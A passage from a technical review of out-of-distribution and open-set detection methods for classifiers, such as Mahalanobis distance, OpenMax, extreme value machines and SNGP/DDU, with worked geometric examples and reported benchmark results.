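The system rejects a message that falls outside every ball and otherwise assigns it to the nearest mean.

Enlarging a ball lowers the loss for every training sentence outside it and raises it by the same amount for every sentence inside. The loss is therefore lowest when the radius equals the median distance, with half the sentences outside. For a class in the two-class example, the radius would be 1.18, and the system would reject half of all known inputs. But a system that rejected half of each known class could not reach an F-measure above 67%, and the paper reports up to 88.6% on known intents. The radii must have been larger than the median distance of the test sentences, and the loss does not explain why.

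The researchers hid some of the intents during training and used them as unknown inputs in the test. These are the percentages of messages that each method handled correctly:

| Messages | Intents known | Softmax threshold of 0.5 | OpenMax | Learned radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' questions | 25% | 43.7 | 49.9 | 78.9 |
| | 75% | 75.9 | 77.5 | 81.1 |
| Requests to an assistant | 25% | 47.0 | 68.5 | 87.6 |
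| | 75% | 74.1 | 76.8 | 86.3 |
| Titles of programming questions | 25% | 28.7 | 40.3 | 86.7 |
| | 75% | 72.2 | 74.4 | 82.8 |

The gaps in the 25% rows exaggerate the differences between the methods. About three-quarters of the bank questions in that test were unknown, so a system that rejected everything would have scored about 75%. The F-measure on known intents is more informative, at 70.9% for the learned radii and 50.6% for the softmax threshold. The comparison used a fixed threshold for softmax and default settings for OpenMax (described below), so part of the learned radii's advantage may come from better-placed thresholds.

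A follow-up paper, *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), also changes the features. For each training sentence, the method compares the distances to the nearest and next-nearest class means, and it concentrates training on sentences for which these distances are similar.

### Several prototypes per class

A single ball around the class mean fits badly if the class consists of separate groups, such as a machine's readings when idle and at full load, because the mean may lie in the empty space between them. Using several prototypes per class replaces the large ball with smaller ones, but someone has to decide how many prototypes each class needs.

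Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, vary the number of prototypes during training. Their method splits a prototype in two if the examples around it vary more than twice as much as is usual for their class. Later it removes prototypes that lie too close to another class relative to their distance from the rest of their own class. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the system accepted an average of 25.3% of unknown images across five datasets, compared with 43.0% without splitting and removal.

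The gain depends on a precise choice of splitting factor. Changing it from 2.0 to 1.9 raised the share of unknown inputs accepted from 25.3% to 36.7%, and changing it to 2.1 raised the share to 38.6%. Both are above the 33.4% accepted by the best competing method with a fixed number of prototypes. A developer without examples of unknown inputs has no obvious way to find the right value. The gain was also much smaller on four sets of unknown images that resemble the known ones. The system accepted 63.6% of these on average, against 66.5% for the same competitor. On one of the four sets, CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.677, below the 0.763 of a plain confidence threshold.

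### Ellipsoids

A ball extends equally far in all directions, but most classes do not. Suppose the developer records the second feature of the two-class example in units a tenth as large, so that its standard deviation becomes 10. A disc that holds 95% of the right-hand class now needs a radius of nearly 20, so it accepts inputs almost 20 standard deviations from the class's centre along the first feature.

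The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. With $\mu_k$ for the mean of class $k$,

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, the covariance of all training examples around their own class means. (Strictly, this is a squared distance.) The system rejects an input if the smallest $\mathrm{MD}_k$ exceeds a threshold, so the acceptance region is a union of ellipsoids of the same shape and size, one per class. With the rescaled feature, the threshold that keeps 95% of a class gives an ellipse that reaches 2.45 horizontally and 24.5 vertically. Changing the units, or applying any other invertible linear transformation, leaves the distances as they were.

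If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, a threshold on the smallest Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to a threshold on the highest class density. The boundary is therefore closed as long as $\Sigma$ is non-singular.

Kimin Lee and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to neural-network features in 2018, and it has worked very well for some networks and badly for others. Müller and Hein (2025) trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors in *Mahalanobis++*. Gaussian vectors with many dimensions all have nearly the same length within a class. In SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 1,024 features, the lengths vary far more, both within and between classes. Unknown images with short feature vectors got small distances, so the system accepted them. Images of a single colour often produce short vectors because they cause little activity in the network.

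Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. They set the threshold to accept 95% of known ImageNet images, then measured the share of unknown images accepted. For SwinV2-B, this share fell from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of unknown images that its makers checked for known objects. Averaged over 44 networks and five sets of unknown images, it fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Only three networks did worse, and two of these came from a training recipe whose features already had well-behaved lengths. In a separate test of a SwinV2 network on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, the plain distance failed on 10 kinds and the normalised version on none.

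### Distance to the training examples

A developer can also measure an input's distance to the training examples instead of to prototypes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example as the score.

With $k = 1$ and a threshold $r$, the acceptance region is a union of balls of radius $r$, one around each training example. With larger $k$, it consists of the points that lie in at least $k$ of these balls. Either way, the region is bounded because it lies within finitely many balls, and with enough examples it can follow a class of any shape, including rings and crescents. A larger $k$ protects against stray examples. A single mislabelled photograph adds a whole ball to the region when $k = 1$, but when $k = 10$, a point near that photograph is accepted only if at least nine other training examples also lie within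 $r$ of the point.

The score is in effect a density estimate. If the $k$-th nearest of $n$ examples lies at distance $r_k$, the density nearby is roughly $k/(nV)$, where $V$ is the volume of a ball of radius $r_k$. In the two-class example, with $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the earlier density threshold of 0.004 corresponds to a distance of 0.89. The method therefore shares the weakness of other density estimates in high dimensions, where even the nearest neighbours are far away. The system also has to store the training features and search them for every new input.

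### Ratios of distances

The same distance to the nearest training example is weaker evidence that an input is unfamiliar in a sparse region than in a crowded one. Mendes Júnior and colleagues therefore use a ratio of distances instead of a fixed distance threshold, as described in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition* (Geng and Chen, 2018). The system accepts an input if $d_1/d_2 \le \sigma$, where $d_1$ is the distance to the nearest training example, $d_2$ is the distance to the nearest example of any other class, and $\sigma$ is a threshold below 1.

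The ratio tends to 1 far from the data, which closes the boundary. If no two training examples are more than $D$ apart, the triangle inequality gives $d_2 \le d_1 + D$, so an accepted input must satisfy

$$\frac{d_1}{d_1 + D} \le \sigma, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d_1 \le \frac{\sigma D}{1 - \sigma}.$$

Suppose the two class centres are the only training examples and $\sigma = 0.5$. The region for the right-hand class is then a disc of radius 2.67 centred at (3.33, 0), and it holds about 86% of the class. The ratio is 0.997 at (2, 50), 0.67 at (10, 0) and 1 at (0, 0). All three ratios exceed $\sigma$, so the same test rejects both the ambiguous point (0, 0) and the two unfamiliar ones.

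The drawback is that the size of the region depends on the gap between the known classes, not on how spread out they are. If the centres were at (−20, 0) and (20, 0), the disc would have a radius of 26.7, even though the classes were no more spread out. Geng and Chen illustrate how an unknown class beside an isolated known one gets the known label. They add that the rule uses only two training examples, so an outlier can change the decision.

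### OpenMax

In the methods described so far, the developer chooses the cut-off distance by trying thresholds. Two methods from Terrance Boult's group instead derive it from extreme value theory, which describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. Under mild conditions, the maximum of many independent draws from any distribution follows one of only three families of distribution. Because distances cannot be negative, these methods use the Weibull family.

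Bendale and Boult built OpenMax in 2016 as a replacement for the softmax layer of a trained network. It works on the vector of class scores:

1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training examples that the network labels correctly.
2. Measure the distance of each of those examples from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. Its cumulative distribution function $F_i$ gives the probability that an input at a given distance $d_i$ is an outlier for class $i$.
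3. For a new input, take the $\alpha$ highest-scoring classes, ranked $i = 1, \dots, \alpha$, and multiply each score $v_i$ by $\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}F_i(d_i)$.
4. Give the score removed in this way to an extra class, "unknown", so that $\hat v_0 = \sum_i v_i(1 - \omega_i)$.
5. Apply softmax to all the scores, and reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the winning confidence is too low.

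The paper has $1 - F_i$ where step 3 has $F_i$, but that would shrink the scores of typical inputs and leave outliers' scores unchanged, the opposite of what its text describes. Suppose $\alpha = 10$ and the leading class has a score of 20, with the others near zero. If the input is certainly an outlier, the leading score drops to 2, "unknown" gets 18, and the system rejects the input. If the outlier probability is 0.02, the leading score drops only to 19.6, "unknown" gets 0.4, and the system accepts the input.

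Bendale and Boult claim that this bounds the open space risk in the space of class scores. They argue that the outlier probability rises with distance from the class mean, so the class probability must fall, making it a compact abating probability. But the class probability is only guaranteed to fall if the scores are positive. For example, an input with a score of 1 for one class and −100 for the other 999 is very far from every class mean, so every outlier probability is essentially 1. The leading score becomes 0.1, but the score for "unknown" is −359 because it includes the negative scores of the runners-up. OpenMax therefore accepts the input with a confidence of almost 1, and does the same if −100 becomes −1,000,000, so the boundary is open. Rejecting inputs directly on the outlier probability would close it in the space of scores, but Bendale and Boult found a fixed cut-off hard to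 calibrate.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network, with 50,000 images from its 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 other categories and 15,000 "fooling" images that other researchers had constructed to get high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a softmax threshold did. It was best at rejecting the fooling images, whose pattern of scores looks nothing like a real photograph's. They note that images from an unknown class closely related to a known one, such as another kind of shark, may not look different enough to reject.

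### The extreme value machine

Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, apply the same theory to the gaps between classes. For each training example $x_i$, they find the nearest examples of other classes and halve the distances. Each half-distance estimates how far the class could extend from $x_i$ before reaching the midpoint to a rival. They fit a Weibull distribution with scale $\lambda_i$ and shape $\kappa_i$ to these values, and the probability that a new input $x$ lies inside the margin is

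$$\Psi_i(x) = e^{-\left(\|x - x_i\|/\lambda_i\right)^{\kappa_i}}.$$

Many of these functions overlap, so the method keeps only a small subset of the examples, called extreme vectors, such that every training example has a probability of at least 0.5 under the function of at least one extreme vector. Finding the smallest such subset is NP-hard, so a greedy algorithm approximates it. The method assigns a new input to the class with the highest $\Psi_i$, or rejects the input if that value is below a threshold $\delta$.

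An extreme vector accepts inputs within a distance of $\lambda_i\,(\ln 1/\delta)^{1/\kappa_i}$, which is 3.03 for $\lambda_i = 2$, $\kappa_i = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The accepted region is a finite union of balls, one around each extreme vector, so the boundary is closed. As with the ratio, the balls are large where rival classes are far away, so an isolated class gets a loose region.

On images of letters, the Extreme Value Machine matched the best support vector method of the time while storing far fewer examples. On ImageNet, starting with 50 classes and adding 50 at a time up to 200, it clearly beat Nearest Non-Outlier. The link to extreme values was weak in that experiment, though, because each fit worked best with 33,998 neighbours, about half of the first batch of training examples. Rudd and colleagues justify this large number by arguing that a space of 4,096 features has many more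 directions in which an example can be extreme.

### Length-normalised features accept a cone

Rudd and colleagues got poor results with Euclidean distance when they applied the extreme value machine to ImageNet, so they switched to cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Mahalanobis++ and the published nearest-neighbour method also discard length, because they divide each feature vector by its length.

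If a score does not depend on a vector's length, the vectors $z$, $10z$ and $1{,}000{,}000z$ all get the same score. When one vector is accepted, so is every other vector on the ray from the origin through it, so the acceptance region in the original feature space is a cone. The bounded region that the formulas describe exists only on the unit sphere.

In the two-class example, suppose the system accepts an input if its direction from the origin is within 69° of the direction to a class centre, which keeps about 95% of each class. The accepted region is two infinite wedges, which include both (10, 0) and (1,000,000, 0). They exclude (2, 50), whose direction is 88° from the horizontal, but moving that point right to (20, 50) gets it accepted.

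Normalising nevertheless improved detection for 41 of the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested. The unknown images that had fooled the plain distance had unusually short feature vectors rather than long ones, and the normalised score depends on a vector's direction, not its length. A developer who also wants a closed boundary can keep the normalised score and reject any feature vector longer than some limit. This cuts off the cone, and a generous limit rejects hardly any known inputs.

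### Relative Mahalanobis distance accepts a cylinder

When there are many features, most may not help to tell unknown inputs from known ones, but they all add to the squared Mahalanobis distance. For a Gaussian class with 1,024 features, the squared distance of the class's own inputs averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of 45. An unknown input that differs from the class by 5 standard deviations in one direction adds only 25, which is easy to miss within that variation.

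Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a background term:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z) = \mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z).$$

Here $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the Mahalanobis distance to the mean $\mu_0$ of all the training data, computed with their total covariance $\Sigma_0$. The resulting score is called the relative Mahalanobis distance. Multiplying it by $-\tfrac12$ and adding a constant gives the logarithm of the ratio between a Gaussian density for the class and one for all the data.

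The subtraction opens the boundary. To see why, split each example's deviation from the overall mean into two parts, $z_i - \mu_0 = (z_i - \mu_k) + (\mu_k - \mu_0)$. The cross terms vanish in the covariance, because the deviations within a class add up to zero, which leaves

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B, \qquad B = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}(\mu_k - \mu_0)(\mu_k - \mu_0)^\top,$$

where $N_k$ of the $N$ examples belong to class $k$. The total covariance is the within-class covariance plus the covariance between the class means.

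Now transform the features so that $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix and $\mu_0$ moves to the origin, and rotate the axes to line up with the main directions of $B$. None of this changes the distances. Along an axis where the class means have variance $b$ and class $k$ has the coordinate $m$, an input with coordinate $t$ contributes

$$(t - m)^2 - \frac{t^2}{1 + b}.$$

If $b$ is positive, the contribution grows without limit as $t$ moves away from zero. If the class means do not differ along the axis, then $b$ and $m$ are both zero and the contribution is $t^2 - t^2 = 0$ for every $t$. The score is constant along every such axis, so the region is an unbounded cylinder.

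In the two-class example, $\Sigma$ is the identity and $B$ has a variance of 4 horizontally and 0 vertically. The relative distance to the right-hand class is

$$(x_1 - 2)^2 + x_2^2 - \frac{x_1^2}{5} - x_2^2 = 0.8x_1^2 - 4x_1 + 4,$$

and $x_2$ has dropped out. The score is −0.8 at both (2, 0) and (2, 50). A threshold that keeps 95% of known inputs accepts two vertical strips, where $|x_1|$ lies between about 0.4 and 4.6. It rejects (0, 0) and (10, 0).

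With $K$ classes, the means differ along at most $K - 1$ axes. For 10 classes and 512 features, the region is unbounded along at least 503 axes. With 1,000 classes and 768 features, the means can differ along every axis, which makes the region bounded but very long along axes where they differ only slightly. Meinke and Hein avoided the problem in their ratio of densities by making the background wider than the known data in every direction, whereas here it is wider only where the class means differ.

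The cancellation also makes the method work. Ren and colleagues simulated data in which known and unknown inputs differed in one feature and shared the same mean in all the others. The AUROC was 0.831 for the plain distance and 1.000 for the relative one. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810, and on DNA sequences from unknown bacteria it raised it from 0.531 to 0.690. The advantage mostly disappeared on image networks that had trained first on a large general collection and then on the known classes. One of these, a vision transformer, reached 0.944 with the plain distance and 0.931 with the relative one. Ren and colleagues suspect that the training on the known classes had already removed the unhelpful features. A developer can keep the benefit and close the boundary by also requiring inputs to pass a loose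 threshold on the plain distance.

*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) produces a cylinder more directly. It applies large pretrained image models to new tasks without further training. A new task may use only some of a model's features, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies noise in the unused ones because it divides by the variance in each direction. *ReMaD* therefore keeps only the directions that together hold 95% or 99% of the within-class variance. This beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons across three models and four sets of known images. With one of the models and ImageNet as the known data, the AUROC on clearly different images rose from 0.856 to 0.905.

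The resulting distance does not change when an input moves along the directions that the method drops, which are those where known inputs vary least. Suppose the classes in the two-class example had a vertical standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. The horizontal direction would account for 99.01% of the within-class variance, so the method would drop the vertical one. The point (2, 50) would then have a distance of zero, even though it would lie 500 standard deviations from the right-hand class.

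## Closed in feature space, open in input space

*ReMaD* opens its boundary by dropping directions from the feature space. A network can also drop directions earlier, while it computes the features, and no distance measured afterwards can recover them. Most current methods have this problem because they draw their boundary around a trained network's features rather than raw inputs.

Let $\phi$ be the function that turns an input into its feature vector, and let $A$ be the accepted set of feature vectors, such as a ball around a class mean. The acceptance region in the input space is everything that the network maps into $A$:

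$$\phi^{-1}(A) = \{x : \phi(x) \in A\}.$$

Mathematicians call this set the preimage of $A$. A bounded $A$ can have an unbounded preimage. Suppose that in the two-class example the network ignores the second coordinate:

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi(x_1, x_2) &= x_1,\\
A &= \{z : |z - 2| \le 1.96\}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $A$ is a ball of radius 1.96 around the feature of the right-hand class's centre, and it contains 95% of that class. Its preimage is the infinite strip where $x_1$ lies between 0.04 and 3.96. The point (2, 50) has the same feature as the class centre, 2, so the system accepts it with the best possible score. Deep SVDD's training objective produced a similar strip. Ordinary classification can produce one too, because the correct confidence in this example depends only on $x_1$, so keeping $x_2$ does not improve the classifier.

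The boundary can be closed even when there are fewer features than inputs. If the single feature were the distance from (2, 0), accepting values up to 2.45 would give a disc. For a ReLU network, the argument about rays gives an exact test when $A$ is a ball. Far enough along any ray, from any starting point, the features take the form $\beta u + a$, where $\beta$ is the distance travelled. If $u$ is not zero, they eventually leave $A$. If $u$ is zero, they stop changing, and the system accepts the rest of the ray if $a$ lies in $A$. The boundary is open exactly when such an accepted ray exists.

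### Feature collapse

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, use the name "feature collapse" for a network that maps unknown inputs onto the features of known ones. Their example also has two coordinates, both drawn from a standard Gaussian, and a label that depends only on the sign of the first. They ask what a system should do with the input (1, 1000). If the second coordinate is a medical measurement, a value of 1,000 is alarming and the system should reject the input. If it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The training data cannot settle which case applies.

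Some scores miss a difference between known and unknown inputs even when the features retain it. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives an upper bound on the gap between the two groups' average energy scores when the groups differ mainly in directions that the last layer hardly uses. Suppose the last layer stretches vectors by a factor of at most 1, and by at most 0.01 in those directions. If the groups differ by at most 0.1 in the directions the layer uses and by 10 in the others, their average energies differ by at most 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2. A distance computed on the full feature vector could still detect the difference of 10.

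### Does feature distance answer the right question?

Li and colleagues, who gave the example of an airplane labelled as a cat or a dog, argue that feature distance is the wrong tool for finding unknown inputs. Their argument has these steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier for features that separate its known classes. It has no reason to learn anything else.
2. An unknown input may share exactly those features. A dog can match whatever separates trucks from cars.
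3. If a known and an unknown input have the same features, every score computed from the features is the same for both. This includes the class scores, so confidence and energy fail as well.
4. When the features do differ, the difference usually lies in a few directions, while a distance adds up all of them.
5. Which directions matter depends on the unknown inputs, and the developer does not have these during training.
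6. A feature distance therefore measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training. The developer wanted to know whether the input comes from a different distribution.

Step 3 follows logically, but steps 1 and 2 are weaker than they may look. A network can retain information that training does not reward, and "may share" does not specify how often sharing happens.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a stronger version of step 1 under idealised conditions. They split each input into class features, which determine the label within the training data, and domain features, which show what kind of input it is, such as an X-ray. They assume that the two are independent, and that training minimises

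$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y),$$

where $z$ is the network's feature vector, $y$ is the label, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If all the training images are X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help with the diagnosis. Storing that fact in $z$ raises the first term and does nothing for the second, so the best $z$ contains no domain information at all. Real training only approximates this objective. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure the mutual information directly.

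*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) supports step 6. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis testing, the best score for separating known from unknown inputs is the density ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. A feature distance contains no information about $p_{\text{out}}$. Even the best score computed from features, the ratio of the two densities in feature space, cannot separate known from unknown inputs whose features coincide.

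But a score that measures something other than whether an input is unknown can still usually identify unknown inputs, and how much harm the mismatch does is an empirical question. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that any alternative also needs some assumption about the unknown inputs. Li and colleagues tested the most direct alternative, an extra class for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

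### What the ImageNet networks had kept

Li and colleagues studied two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, all trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The unknown images came from ImageNet-OOD (photographs of other ImageNet categories), a collection of textures, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). For each pair of datasets, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both known and unknown images. A real detector never sees the unknown images in advance, so they treated the oracle's result on held-out images as the best any method could achieve with those features.

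Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the known images from the harder unknown ones. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, which slightly overstates the result because the oracle uses a flat boundary, and a curved one might still separate the features.

They then measured how much irrelevant directions reduce the performance of the Mahalanobis distance. They applied PCA to the known and unknown features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

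A developer could not do this in advance, because choosing the directions requires the unknown images. The choice also did not transfer to other datasets. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which discounts directions using only known data, improved detection little or not at all on the transformers.

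Fitting the known features more closely can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. For one of the convolutional networks, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance estimated from the data with the identity matrix. Detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved as the fit to the known images worsened.

Li and colleagues' clearest case of overlap is a small network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of new images from these classes correctly. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. The case is deliberately hard, since the network had never been trained to tell cats from similar animals. Still, the failure could not have been predicted from the network's accuracy on the known classes.

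### Networks that preserve distances

One reply to this argument is to train the network so that it cannot discard differences between inputs. A network preserves distances if there are constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, with $0 < L_1 \le L_2$, such that every pair of inputs satisfies

$$L_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Mathematicians call this the bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower limit closes the boundary in input space, because any input whose features lie within $r$ of a training example's features must itself lie within $r/L_1$ of that example. The upper limit stops a small change in the input from causing a large jump in the features.

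Replacing the feature $x_1$ in the two-class example with the pair $(x_1, 0.1x_2)$ gives $L_1 = 0.1$ and $L_2 = 1$. The point (2, 50) now has the features (2, 5), which are 5 from the class centre, so a ball of radius 2.45 excludes it. The accepted region in input space is a closed but loose ellipse that reaches 24.5 above the centre.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, get the condition from residual layers, which compute $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha$ below 1. The triangle inequality then gives

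$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\ge\; \|x - x'\| - \|g(x) - g(x')\| \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\|x - x'\|,$$

and in the same way an upper limit of $(1+\alpha)\|x - x'\|$. Each further layer multiplies the limits again. For ten layers:

| $\alpha$ | $L_1 = (1-\alpha)^{10}$ | $L_2 = (1+\alpha)^{10}$ | Greatest input distance for a feature distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 58 | 1,024 |
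| 0.9 | $10^{-10}$ | 613 | $10^{10}$ |

A useful guarantee therefore needs a small $\alpha$, but then each layer passes its input through almost unchanged, which limits what the network can learn.

Developers enforce the limit with spectral normalisation. At each training step, the program estimates the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch a vector and scales the weights down if that factor exceeds a chosen value. Spectral normalisation controls only the upper limit, since a network with a constant output also satisfies it. The lower limit comes from the $x$ in $x + g(x)$.

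Real networks break the proof's assumptions. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points out that Liu and colleagues normalise only the convolutions, although batch normalisation layers also stretch their inputs, by factors of up to about 12 in trained residual networks. The proof also requires as many features as input dimensions. If a continuous network has fewer, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that every sphere in the input space, however large, has two opposite points with identical features, so no positive $L_1$ exists. Liu and colleagues call strict preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable" and aim for an approximate version.

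### SNGP, DUQ and DDU

Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), adds spectral normalisation to a network and replaces its last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. As an input's features move away from those of the training examples, SNGP becomes more uncertain and its confidences approach an equal share for every class. An exact Gaussian process with the same kernel would close the accepted region in feature space. For speed, SNGP approximates the kernel with a finite number of cosine waves with random frequencies, and any finite set of waves eventually returns arbitrarily close to its starting values. The region is therefore strictly unbounded, but with hundreds of waves the repeat is too far away to matter.

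DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), from van Amersfoort and colleagues, is a radial basis function classifier on top of a network. It scores class $c$ by

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c\,\phi(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $e_c$ is a prototype of $n$ numbers, $W_c$ is a weight matrix for the class, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the score fades. To prevent collapse, training adds a gradient penalty:

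$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\|^2 - 1\right)^2.$$

The penalty discourages scores that change too slowly with the input as well as scores that change too fast. Van Amersfoort and colleagues concede that the penalty does not rule out collapse, because it has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient. For example, a function equal to $x_1$ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it would incur no penalty even though it ignores $x_2$.

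The penalty improved detection of unfamiliar inputs much more in one test than in another. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, it raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927. An ordinary network scored 0.906. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and lengthened each pass through the training data from 27 to 103 seconds. With clothing as the known data and handwritten digits as the unknown, the AUROC was 0.948 without the penalty and at best 0.955 with it. An ordinary network scored 0.843, so most of the improvement over it came from the distance-based output.

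*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method, DDU. It trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual layers and spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian per class to the features. A low density indicates an unfamiliar input, and evenly spread softmax confidences indicate an ambiguous one. DUQ uses a single score for both, so an input between two prototypes can seem as unfamiliar as one far from all of them.

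Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with averages over 25 runs:

| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DDU matched an ensemble with a fraction of the computation, while DUQ did worse than the ordinary network. On a larger and harder test, DDU's residual networks gained more over plain confidence, but their AUROCs were still low. The known data was ImageNet, and the unknown data was ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because they fool ImageNet classifiers. DDU reached 0.594 and 0.632 on two residual networks, compared with about 0.51 for confidence. It reached only 0.517 on VGG-16, which has no residual layers.

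DUQ was also hard to train. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same problem on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, attributes it to the gradient penalty, and replaces the penalty with spectral normalisation.

It is less clear that distance preservation explains the successes. The original SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), leaves that question to future work. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) found that some feature-regularisation techniques correlate only weakly with detection performance, and that the resulting uncertainties track a network's errors poorly when the images gradually change. They add that distance preservation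 depends on how distance between inputs is measured, and that spectral normalisation uses the ordinary distance between lists of pixel values, which may not reflect what the images show.

These methods remain in use. The software library *probly* (2026) includes both DUQ and DDU. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) finds the whole family attractive for systems that must respond quickly, but repeats Postels and colleagues' warning that results depend on architecture and training choices.

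### Features from broader training

Another approach is to use features from a network that had to learn more than the known classes. Self-supervised training, for example, uses tasks that need no labels, such as matching two crops of the same picture.

Yang and colleagues tested this on datasets that each cover a narrow domain, such as colon tissue, satellite images or playing cards. They held back a third of the classes in each dataset as unknown classes from the same domain, and used digits, house numbers, textures and other images as inputs from other domains. The pretrained network was DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of images without labels. The AUROCs are averages over the datasets, excluding one of photographs of rocks:

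| Features and score | New classes, same domain | Inputs from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 unchanged, nearest neighbours | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| DINOv2 after further training on the known classes, nearest neighbours | 0.758 | 0.910 |
| ResNet-50 trained on the known classes, nearest neighbours | 0.761 | 0.911 |
| The same ResNet-50, with unchanged DINOv2 as a first filter | 0.758 | 0.992 |

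DINOv2's unchanged features almost always detect an image from another domain but often miss a new class within the same domain. Further training on the known classes improves detection of new classes but brings back some of the collapse, even though the network started from DINOv2's weights.

The filter in the last row combines the two. It rejects an image whose distance to its 50th nearest training image in DINOv2's features exceeds a threshold set to accept 99% of training images. A second detector, which uses the classifier's own features, then checks the remaining images. The system accepts only images that fall in the preimages of both acceptance regions. The filter worked poorly on the rocks, where unusual training images, including one of a marble countertop, raised the threshold.

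Larger networks and broader training improve performance on the harder task of recognising new ImageNet categories, but slowly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, Li and colleagues found that the maximum logit accepted 80% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest DINOv2 network. Even for that network, the oracle's shortfall was above 5%. Some of the gain from pretraining may come from images of the "unknown" classes in the pretraining data. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from the larger ImageNet collection, and among 54 networks, those pretrained on that collection had much higher AUROCs on ImageNet-OOD than others with similar accuracy.

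A frozen network can also serve several tasks. *Geometry over Density* reduces each image to two numbers from a diffusion model: the total size of the model's noise predictions and how much they change from step to step. A new task then needs only about 100 known images and no training. But each pair of numbers has an enormous preimage. The method performs near chance at telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, which shows that very different pictures can share the same two numbers.

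### Inputs built to land in the accepted region

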